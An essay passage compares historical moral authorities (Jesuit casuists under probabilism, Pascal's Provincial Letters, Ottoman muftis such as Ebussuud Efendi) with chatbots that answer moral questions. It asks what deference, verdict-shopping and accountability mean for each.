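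In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Catholic casuists, many of them Jesuits, worked through difficult cases in manuals for priests who heard confessions. Many accepted *probabilism*, which allowed people to follow an opinion supported by good arguments or a respected authority, even if the opposite opinion had better arguments. Blaise Pascal ridiculed the casuists in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57). In one letter, a Jesuit explains that a gentleman can accept a challenge without committing the sin of duelling if he goes for a walk in the field where his enemy will be and defends himself if the man attacks. In another, Pascal objects that a priest has to absolve anyone who relied on a probable opinion, even if the priest thinks it false.

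Pascal objected that a person who could choose among enough authorities could get permission for nearly anything. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin reply that he was attacking the misuse of casuistry, and that careful reasoning about cases is still a good way to do ethics. Popes, who could overrule the casuists, condemned long lists of their lax opinions in the 1660s and in 1679. The Church also banned Pascal's letters, which he had published under a false name. Penitents had to answer to God for what they did, and priests had to answer for whom they absolved.

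In Islamic law, a *fatwa* is an answer that a scholar, called a mufti, gives to a question. The questioner is usually free to ask another mufti, whereas a judge's ruling binds the parties. Muftis normally accept the facts as the questioner tells them, so a man who misdescribes his divorce gets an answer that doesn't apply to it. In the Ottoman Empire, clerks often redrafted questions so that the chief mufti could answer in a word or two. By one account, Ebussuud Efendi, who held the post from 1545 to 1574, once answered more than 1,400 questions in a day. Other muftis could disagree with a fatwa, and some jurists held that a qualified mufti should pay for losses he caused by contradicting a clear text. Muslims attribute to Muhammad a saying that believers should consult their own hearts, whatever rulings other people give them.

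A chatbot resembles these authorities in several ways. It works from one side of the story, as a mufti does, and it answers far more strangers than Ebussuud did. A user who dislikes its verdict can rephrase the question or try another model, which is easier than finding a second Jesuit. It can give detailed reasons, like the author of a responsum, though these may not be what produced the verdict. It is more open than any of them in one respect, because a villager who knows no Hebrew, Latin or Arabic can argue with it for as long as they like. But unlike Tarfon, who had a donkey to lose, a chatbot has nothing with which to pay for its mistakes. The company behind it could pay if the law required this, but it may never have considered the user's question, whereas Tarfon had looked into the case and could explain his ruling.

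These traditions show that most people in a community can defer on many moral questions for centuries without the community losing its morality. They are much weaker evidence about automation, because in each of them some people kept deliberating. The nearest thing to an exception is an old claim that Sunni jurists had closed "the gate of *ijtihad*", meaning fresh legal reasoning, by about the tenth century and only followed settled rulings afterwards. The historian Wael Hallaq argued in 1984 that the jurists had never really stopped practising *ijtihad*.
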